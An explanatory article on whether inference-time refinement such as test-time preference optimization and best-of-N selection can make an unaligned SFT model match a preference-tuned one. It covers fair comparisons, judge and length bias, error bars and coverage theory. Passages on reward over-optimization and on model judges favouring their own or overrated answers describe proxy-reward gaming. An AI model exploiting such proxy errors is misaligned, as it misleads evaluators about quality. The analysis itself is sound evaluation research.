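# Can refinement at inference time make an unaligned language model match an aligned one, and what does it cost?

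## Pretrained, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developers set by training. In the work discussed here, aligning a model means making its answers fit people's preferences, so that they are more helpful, more honest or less harmful. Developers usually do this by training the weights on comparisons between better and worse answers. They can also leave the weights unchanged and use more computation on each question. The model then writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the best one or has the model improve it. This is called refinement at inference time, where "inference" means running a trained model.

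Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* that, after two rounds of refinement, an "unaligned" model with 70 billion parameters outperformed an aligned one on almost every benchmark tested. The starting model was unaligned only in the sense that it had no preference training of its own. It had already learned from example answers to some 939,000 prompts.

### The three stages

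The main experiments use Meta's Llama 3.1 family of models and the Tülu 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Both date from 2024, and newer models have long overtaken them. Tülu 3 remains convenient for research because its developers released the weights after every stage of training, along with the data and code (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024).

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A pretrained model, also called a base model, has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions of the same kind.

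In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The Tülu 3 collection includes 100,000 prompts from real conversations with GPT-4, about 220,000 synthetic mathematics problems and about 111,000 prompts on safety and on when to refuse. GPT-4o wrote the solutions to the synthetic mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for a set of synthetic coding tasks. Both models are preference-tuned, so the Tülu 3 SFT model has indirectly received some preference training by imitating their answers.

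In the last stage, the model learns from comparisons between answers. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on about 271,000 pairs of answers and their 70-billion-parameter model on about 334,000, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method explained below. They then added a short round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as school mathematics. For its "Instruct" models, Meta alternates SFT and DPO over six rounds, with fresh human comparisons in each.

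The released checkpoints make it possible to see what the comparisons add. These are the scores that Lambert and colleagues give for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

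The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, meaning the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference model's, corrected for judges' preference for longer answers. It nearly doubles, while the average rises by less than four points and the safety score falls. On this evidence, an SFT model is a competent and rather cautious assistant, and most of the gap refinement would have to close is in how much judges like its open-ended answers.

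### What the papers call "unaligned"

Li and colleagues call a model unaligned if it has had no preference training. Their unaligned model is the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, which they relabel "Llama-3.1-70B-SFT", although Meta has released no such model. They compare it with two aligned models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a DPO model that they trained from the same SFT checkpoint, using different data from that used to train Tülu 3's own DPO model.

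The other main comparison is in *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), which mostly uses the term "base" model, meaning whichever model it samples from. In one set of experiments that is the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. In another it is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Instruct model, which Meta had already preference-tuned. None of these experiments starts from a pretrained model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts all post-training as alignment, including SFT, so by its definition the Tülu 3 SFT model is already partly aligned.

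### How a reward model learns from pairs

Both routes need a way to turn preferences into something a computer can optimise. This is usually a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers generally build one by replacing the last layer of an existing language model with a layer that outputs this score.

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the preferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the scores to the choices:

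P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt would not change the probabilities. Scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt but have no fixed meaning across prompts.

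These preferences can come from people or from a language model. Meta asked human annotators to compare answers from two models and grade the strength of their preference on four levels, and kept only the clearer cases. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

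Human labels are noisy. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two early studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and stress that any reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

### What RLHF and DPO do to the weights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training writes answers to a stream of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

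average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is essential. Korbak and colleagues show that without it the best possible solution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and they list many experiments in which the text lost fluency and variety as a result. The penalty also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

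DPO trains on the preference pairs directly. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, relative to the starting model, with the largest adjustments where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Training doesn't involve generating answers or scoring them with a reward model, but the pairs must be labelled beforehand, either by people or automatically. Li and colleagues used a reward model to label theirs. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO scored slightly lower on average than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They had not tuned the PPO setup much and thought more effort might improve it.

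### The target that both routes approximate

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal model gives an answer the probability

p(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbols are as follows:

- x is the prompt and y is a complete answer, from first token to last.
- p_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting, or reference, model gives to that answer. In most of the experiments the reference is an SFT model.
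- r(x,y) is the reward model's score.
- β is the same number as in the penalty above. A small β lets the reward dominate; a large one keeps the result close to the starting model.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get true probabilities one must divide by Z(x), the sum of the right-hand side over every possible answer.

Suppose a model could give only three answers to some question. The target would then look like this:

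| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 40% | 13% |
| B | 25% | 1 | 39% | 35% |
| C | 5% | 2 | 21% | 52% |

The formula only reweights answers the starting model can already produce. With β at 0.5, a reward of 2 multiplies an answer's weight by about 55. This greatly raises the chance of an answer that starts at 5%, but an answer that starts at one in a billion remains very unlikely. The result therefore depends on how much probability the starting model already gives to the answers one hopes to find, which is usually called coverage.

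Real models have far too many possible answers for anyone to add up Z(x), so every method has to approximate. DPO gets round the sum with some algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so Z(x) cancels out. This leaves a formula for the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and Rafailov and colleagues use that formula to train the weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this step with making training simpler and more stable.

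Korbak and colleagues treat the target distribution as the result of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Statisticians generally approximate such distributions either by fitting a simpler model, as preference training does, or by drawing samples that approximately follow the distribution, as inference methods do. This view helps separate two kinds of failure. An error in the reward model makes the target wrong for both approaches. Even when the target is right, the approaches can differ in how closely they match it.

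Training fits one set of weights for all prompts at once. Faria and Smith argue that this must sacrifice accuracy on individual prompts to achieve a good average, whereas a sampling method can work on one prompt for as long as the budget allows. However, the sampling method must start again with each new prompt.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same target to agents, models that act in many steps, with whole sequences of actions in place of answers. The method is meant for commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot train. It runs several attempts in parallel, dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones along the way. With enough computation, it beat a reinforcement-learning method that trains the weights. It needs a small extra model, trained on trial runs, to estimate which attempts are promising. More generally, refinement at inference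 time avoids training the main model, but somebody still has to train the reward model first.

### Three inference methods

Best-of-N draws N answers independently and returns the one with the highest reward. In critique and revision, the reward model selects from the answers so far, the language model explains what is good and bad about them and rewrites accordingly, and the process repeats. Markov chain sampling starts with one answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and keeps or rejects each new version by a rule that depends on the change in reward.

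Some of these methods are more closely tied to the target distribution than others. Markov chain sampling converges on it for a fixed β, given enough steps. Best-of-N has no fixed β, but Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, raising N acts roughly like lowering β, so drawing more samples relies more heavily on the reward model. Critique and revision has no comparable derivation. The criticism becomes part of the prompt and changes the probabilities of the answers that follow, and Li and colleagues' procedure returns the highest-scoring answer it has found, with no penalty for departing from the starting model.

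Training and inference-time refinement sometimes overlap. Meta used best-of-N sampling to make fine-tuning data for Llama 3. It sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest.

### A rule of thumb for compute

Counting arithmetic operations lets us compare the compute used by alignment training and by refinement at inference time. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to change the weights adds about 4 more. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the total that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives for pretraining. These estimates leave out some extra work that grows with the length of the text.

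Generating a 500-token answer with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 70 billion × 500 = 7 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.07 PFLOP (1 PFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). Training the same model once on those 500 tokens takes 0.21 PFLOP.

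## What a fair comparison must hold equal

An unaligned model can appear to match an aligned one because refinement works or because the comparison favours the unaligned model. In a fair test, both sides start from the same model, use the same preference information and get the same compute for each question. The test also needs a judge that plays no part in choosing the answers, scoring that accounts for answer length, and enough prompts to tell a real difference from chance.

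The results of Li and colleagues show how much these conditions matter. They call their critique-and-revision method test-time preference optimization (TPO). Its standard setting starts with five answers and adds five more in each of two rounds. These are win rates, in percent, for models with 70 billion parameters:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
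| SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 |
| SFT with TPO | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 |
| DPO, trained from the SFT model | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 |
| Meta's Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 |
| Meta's Instruct with TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 contains 805 typical user requests, and Arena-Hard contains harder ones. Both measure win rates against a fixed version of GPT-4. The same reward model guided TPO in both rows that use TPO and labelled the training pairs for the DPO model.

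### The same starting model

If the aligned model was not trained from the unaligned one, the gap between them reflects every difference in their training. Meta trained the Instruct model on its own instruction data, so that model differs from the Tülu 3 SFT model in much more than preference training. The DPO model was trained from the same SFT checkpoint, so only the comparison with it isolates the effect of preference training. On the length-controlled measure, the refined SFT model is 3.9 points behind Instruct but 0.7 points ahead of the DPO model.

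An aligned model trained from the same checkpoint can still be a weak baseline. Refinement matched the DPO model in the table, but it would have fallen far short of Lambert and colleagues' own DPO model, which was trained from the same checkpoint and had a length-controlled win rate of 49.6, about 17 points higher. The two teams' scores for the SFT checkpoint were close (26.3 and 27.8), so differences in test setup probably explain little of the gap between the DPO models.

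### The same preference information

The two DPO models were trained on different preference data. Li and colleagues took about 64,000 prompts, sampled five answers to each from the SFT model, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst. Lambert and colleagues used about five times as many pairs, based on GPT-4o's ratings. If one side has better preference data, the difference in results partly reflects the data rather than the methods.

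One reasonable way to keep this equal is to use a single reward model for both sides, as in the table, which isolates how well each method uses the scores. The other is to start both sides from the same preference pairs. Faria and Smith did this with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, comparing a DPO model with a sampling method whose reward model was trained on the same pairs. This tests the whole inference route, including any errors the reward model introduces when it turns pairs into scores.

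When Li and colleagues ran TPO with that Tülu 3 reward model, the SFT model's length-controlled win rate was 33.2. Lambert and colleagues' DPO model, trained on a larger set of similar preference data, scored 49.6. The results come from different papers and the data are not identical, but they suggest that DPO made better use of this kind of data than two rounds of TPO did.

### The same compute for each question

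With TPO, the SFT model writes 15 answers to each question, plus four passages of criticism and advice, while the aligned models it is compared with usually write one answer. On Arena-Hard, the SFT model with TPO leads the plain Instruct model by 10.7 points, but by only 0.2 points when Instruct also gets TPO. On raw AlpacaEval, giving Instruct TPO turns the SFT model's 5.6-point lead into an 8.0-point deficit. Much of the SFT model's apparent advantage therefore came from extra compute, which also helps the aligned model.

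Two models given the same number of samples can still use them differently. Faria and Smith drew 1,024 samples per question for each model. The DPO model, answering by majority vote, averaged 65.6% across five benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 67.1% with their Markov chain method but only 53.5% with best-of-N, so the selection method determined which model scored higher. Majority voting does not use a reward model, so a stricter test would also run the Markov chain method on the DPO model. Matching compute per question also leaves out the compute used for preference training, which matters over a model's whole life.

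### Equal familiarity with the task

A model may also score badly because it is unfamiliar with the kind of answer a test requires. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this handicap by giving every model the same brief training on the task before scoring it. They first applied reinforcement learning with a single example whose answer they knew. Each model then answered each benchmark question 32 times, and the training rewarded answers that agreed with the majority, whether or not they were correct. Because this procedure changes the weights, it is test-time training rather than refinement in the sense used here.

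They applied it to pretrained mathematics models and to versions that other groups had tuned for reasoning. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the tuned versions had led the pretrained one by an average of 27 points in published results. After the extra training, the lead almost disappeared. The change was even larger for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

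| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Published score | After test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Tuned version | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.75 |

The published scores came from other papers, whose test setups may have differed. The gap closed by 44 points. About 4 of those came from the tuned model scoring lower the second time, but most came from a real improvement in the base model's performance. Memorising the test questions does not seem to explain that improvement. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, and the models scored nearly the same on that half as on the other.

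There were exceptions. Models that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead. The single worked example was also essential on an unfamiliar task. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small model trained by majority vote alone ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

The tuned models in this study were trained mostly on problems with checkable answers, and majority voting only works when answers can match exactly. The results therefore provide little evidence about open-ended requests, where preference training has its largest effect. But they show that a large performance gap between a pretrained and a tuned model can come mostly from unfamiliarity with the task, so a fair test should give both models the same preparation.

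### An independent judge

Scoring answers with the reward model that selected them is circular. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above average. The other half of the apparent gain is error, because picking the highest score favors answers that the reward model overrates.

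Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is right. Zhou had a small model judge its own programs and kept one that the model approved. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the true pass rate rose from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. Li and colleagues report their results on two benchmarks, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, as average scores from the reward model that guided most of the refinement. These scores show that TPO raises the reward model's score, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers improved.

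Using a different judge helps only if its errors are different too. AlpacaEval 2's judge is GPT-4 Turbo, which is related to GPT-4o, the model that rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. If the two models share biases, a method that closely follows GPT-4o's ratings will score higher than it should.

Recent studies have found sizeable biases in model judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers with the same content but different formatting. Four judges chose Markdown, with its headings and bullet points, over plain prose by margins of 40 to 76 percentage points, while GPT-4o's margin was 10 points. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The order of the answers had little effect. On length, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred padded answers,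 GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. The test sets were small, but the differences between judges are large enough to affect the measured gain from a long, heavily formatted revision.

Judges may also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this bias in every judge it tested on medical questions, though the size varied. The Qwen models gave the weakest answers in the group, yet each ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did.

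Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and will sometimes choose its own bad answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore checked how often a judge chose an equally bad answer from another model. Such errors accounted for, on average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments. Some bias remained, and on AlpacaEval questions the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points.

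The choice of judge is mostly a problem when the alignment methods being compared differ by small margins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ranked five models with three judges and got the same order each time. But Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 15.1 with Claude, and by 2.0 with Mistral.

### Length

Selection and revision both tend to make answers longer. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, picking the highest score will favour them. Criticism also tends to be about missing material. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, about finding water in the desert, the criticism was that the weaker answer was too simple, and the advice that followed was to add examples and limitations. *Unlocking Recursive Thinking of LLMs* (2025) reports that answers kept getting longer over repeated rounds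 of criticism, while their quality improved little after the first two rounds.

Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled win rate to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit the following formula to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(m + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + d)

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the other terms are:

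- m is the difference in overall strength between the tested model and the reference model.
- ΔL is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.
- φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
- d adjusts for the difficulty of the particular request.

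After fitting the formula, they set ΔL to zero, recalculate the probability for each request and average the results. Suppose m is −0.5, φ is 0.8, d is zero and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The raw win rate is then about 53%, so the model seems slightly better than the reference. Without the length term, the win rate drops to 38%, which is clearly worse.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

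The method does not correct for formatting bias. It also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, although a longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) instead proposes comparing answers with reference answers of similar length.

Correcting for length changes which model wins in the TPO results. The refined SFT model beats Instruct on raw win rate, 40.5 to 34.9, but loses on length-controlled win rate, 33.0 to 36.9. TPO raised the SFT model's raw win rate by 23.7 points but its length-controlled rate by only 5.2. Some of the raw gain may be legitimate, since the SFT model's original answers seem to have been too short to score well with the judge. The Arena-Hard scores, where TPO looks strongest, have no length correction.

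### Sampling error

A benchmark uses a limited number of prompts, and a different set would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula for a win rate p measured on n independent prompts:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval for a win rate is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so the interval is about ±10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, and a margin of ±1 point takes about 9,600.

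Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-N on samples of 100 prompts. TPO won 57.5% of the time against best-of-60. If they used 100 prompts in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 67%, which includes a tie. If they used 100 prompts from each of their three benchmarks, the interval is about 52% to 63%. For TPO's 65.2% win rate against best-of-30, the interval stays above 50% in both cases.

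When two models answer the same prompts, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the difference between them more precise. Miller gives this formula:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. For the length-controlled results of Instruct and the refined SFT model, the margin on the difference is about ±4.7 points if ρ is 0 and ±3.3 if ρ is 0.5. These margins are rough because AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities instead of wins and losses, and the length correction adds uncertainty. Instruct's 3.9-point lead is therefore borderline, and the refined SFT model's 0.7-point lead over the DPO model is effectively a tie.

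The formula can understate the error when prompts are related. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the simple estimate. The formula also doesn't account for biased judges or chance variation between training runs. It is still a useful minimum check. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reports that researchers still mostly publish results without error bars.

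### Replacing preference training or adding to it

Papers on refinement often don't separate the question of whether it can replace preference training from whether it still helps a model that has already had that training, even though a method could do either without the other.

Comparing the same tuned model with and without refinement shows whether refinement still helps after preference training. In Li and colleagues' results, TPO raised Instruct's score by 10.5 points on Arena-Hard and by 2.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. These gains are useful to anyone who already has a tuned model, but they do not justify skipping preference training.

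Whether refinement can replace preference training depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If the alternative is a tuned model that answers once, the refined SFT model only has to match that model with an acceptable amount of compute. If the developer would use refinement anyway, the refined SFT model should be compared with a tuned model that is also refined. TPO added 25.6 points to the SFT model's Arena-Hard score, more than twice what it added to Instruct's, and the two models ended up with about the same score. With length control, Instruct stayed 6.1 points ahead. This pattern suggests that refinement and preference training provide some of the same improvements, but Instruct's separate training history makes it hard to be sure. Applying TPO to the DPO model trained from the same SFT checkpoint would be a cleaner test.

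## Choosing the best of N answers with a reward model

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N independent answers, is the simplest form of refinement at inference time. A server can generate all the answers at once, and N is the only setting to choose.

### How far N samples can go

A short calculation gives the effect of best-of-N under ideal conditions. Place every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the share of the starting model's answers that it outscores, and assume there are no ties. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of N lands below a point u only if all N answers do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the answers that best-of-N returns gives the KL divergence from the starting model:

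KL(best-of-N ‖ starting model) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural. When answers can tie or repeat, the true divergence is smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers used to quote the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues corrected this in 2024.

Suppose a judge that always agrees with the reward model compares the best of N answers with one fresh answer from the same model. The fresh answer wins only if it is the best of all N + 1, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so the ideal win rate for the best of N is N/(N + 1).

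The table gives both quantities for three values of N. Li and colleagues start TPO with 5 answers and compare it with best-of-60, and Faria and Smith draw 1,024 samples per question. The last column gives the average top score, in standard deviations above the mean, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| N | Divergence (upper bound) | Ideal win rate over one sample | Average top score |
|---|---|---|---|
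| 5 | 0.81 | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| 60 | 3.11 | 98.4% | 2.3 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | 3.2 |

Returns shrink quickly because a new answer helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, which becomes less likely as N grows. Going from 1 answer to 5 adds 33 points to the ideal win rate. Going from 5 to 60 adds 15 points, and going from 60 to 1,024 adds only 1.5 points while requiring 964 more answers per question. The divergence still grows by about 0.7 each time N doubles.

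These win rates compare best-of-N with single answers from the starting model, so they don't measure how it would do against a preference-tuned model. Real judges also never agree perfectly with the reward model.

### Coverage

The best of N answers can still be poor if the starting model rarely writes a good one. If a good answer has probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in N samples is

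1 − (1 − p)^N

| N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 5.8% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 64% |

If each sample has probability p of being a good answer, a 95% chance of getting at least one good answer takes about 3/p samples. The exact number is 29 when p is 0.1 and 2,995 when p is 0.001. Best-of-N can therefore make a fairly common kind of answer reliable with few samples, but it needs a great many to find a rare one.

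Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a more general measure of coverage. They imagine a better model that one would like to match, and define

C = the average, over the better model's answers, of (its probability for the answer) / (the starting model's probability for it)

A high C means poor coverage. If the better model gives only the good answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model, C is 1/p, which is 10 and 1,000 in the two cases above.

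### Reward over-optimization

Best-of-N returns a good answer only if one is sampled and the reward model gives it the highest score. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any other. Such a rare mistake barely affects the reward model's average accuracy, but best-of-N returns the bad answer whenever it is sampled. The coverage formula gives the same probability of sampling it as of sampling an equally rare good answer: 0.5% with 5 samples, 5.8% with 60 and 64% with 1,024.

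Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The scores from the small models kept rising, but the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the large model's score with the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimisation lowers the score.

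Huang and colleagues provide a theory of this rise and fall. They assume that each answer has a true reward between 0 and some maximum R, and measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on the starting model's answers. Once N is large enough, best-of-N's average true reward falls short of the better model's by at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + ε · √N

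up to a constant factor. The part divided by N is the risk of not having drawn a good enough answer, which more samples reduce. The part with √N is the risk of picking an answer that the reward model overrates, which more samples increase.

With the best choice of N, the shortfall scales with ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that no method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a shortfall below about ¼ · √C · ε. Halving the reward model's error ε would halve this limit but lower the shortfall that best-of-N can guarantee by only about 37%. A better proof could not close this gap, because they construct cases where best-of-N's shortfall scales with ε^(2/3) even with the best N.

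However, best-of-N comes close to the limit if no answer is much more likely under the better model than under the starting model. Problems where every answer is either right or wrong meet this condition more easily, because the better model can spread its probability across all the correct answers.

### A more cautious way to choose

Best-of-N uses one number, N, to control both how hard it searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two. It aims for the distribution

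p(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − λ) / β)

Here p_ref and r mean the same as in the RLHF target, a larger β again keeps the result closer to the starting model, and λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the λ that makes the weights, max(0, (r − λ)/β), average 1 over those answers.
3. Go through the answers in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first that passes.

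An answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward in the RLHF target, but only linearly in the pessimistic target. In the earlier example, the model has three possible answers, where A has a probability of 70% and a reward of 0, B has 25% and 1, and C has 5% and 2. With β at 0.1, the RLHF target gives C more than 99.9% of the probability, while the pessimistic target gives C 58% and B 42%. β multiplies a different penalty in each target, so the example only illustrates the shapes of the formulas. Still, if C's high score is a mistake, the pessimistic target limits the damage by giving C less of the probability.

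For a fixed β, extra samples bring the output closer to this target instead of pushing it towards ever higher scores, so the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. With the right β, the guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. Setting β exactly requires knowing the coverage and the reward model's error, so in practice developers have to tune it.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on small models, using about 20,000 answers to each question and four reward models. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to giving one random answer:

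| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With OASST, the smallest of the reward models, choosing from 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. Pessimism prevented that loss. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-N still worked well at this N, and pessimism reduced the gain. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so a large N did not lead best-of-N to pick a wrong answer.

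The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but left N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed similarly. The choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection rule.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers. Huang and colleagues ran a small test on 128 AlpacaEval questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to show whether any method was better. The advantage of pessimism is therefore unproven on the open-ended requests where preference training helps most.

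### Is best-of-N really suboptimal?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion. Block was also an author of the 2025 paper. The new work is purely theoretical and does not find an error in the earlier proofs. It changes the assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against the starting model |
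| Reward model's error | Mean squared difference in scores | Share of answer pairs in the wrong order |
| Measure of coverage | Average ratio of probabilities | Excess probability above M times the starting model's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |

The argument for the new assumptions is that developers train reward models on comparisons, which only show which answer is better. Doubling every score would leave best-of-N's choices unchanged but could greatly increase the squared error. Counting wrongly ordered pairs avoids this problem and also suits benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which record which answer wins but not by how much.

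Changing the goal from average reward to win rate matters because of rare answers. The examples that make best-of-N look bad in the 2025 analysis involve a few unlikely answers with very different true rewards. These answers can change the average a lot, but each counts as only one win or loss in a win rate. Sriraman and Block's goal, win rate, is therefore more relevant to matching an aligned model on a chat benchmark. Average reward is the better guide where severity matters, for instance if one answer in a thousand could cause serious harm.

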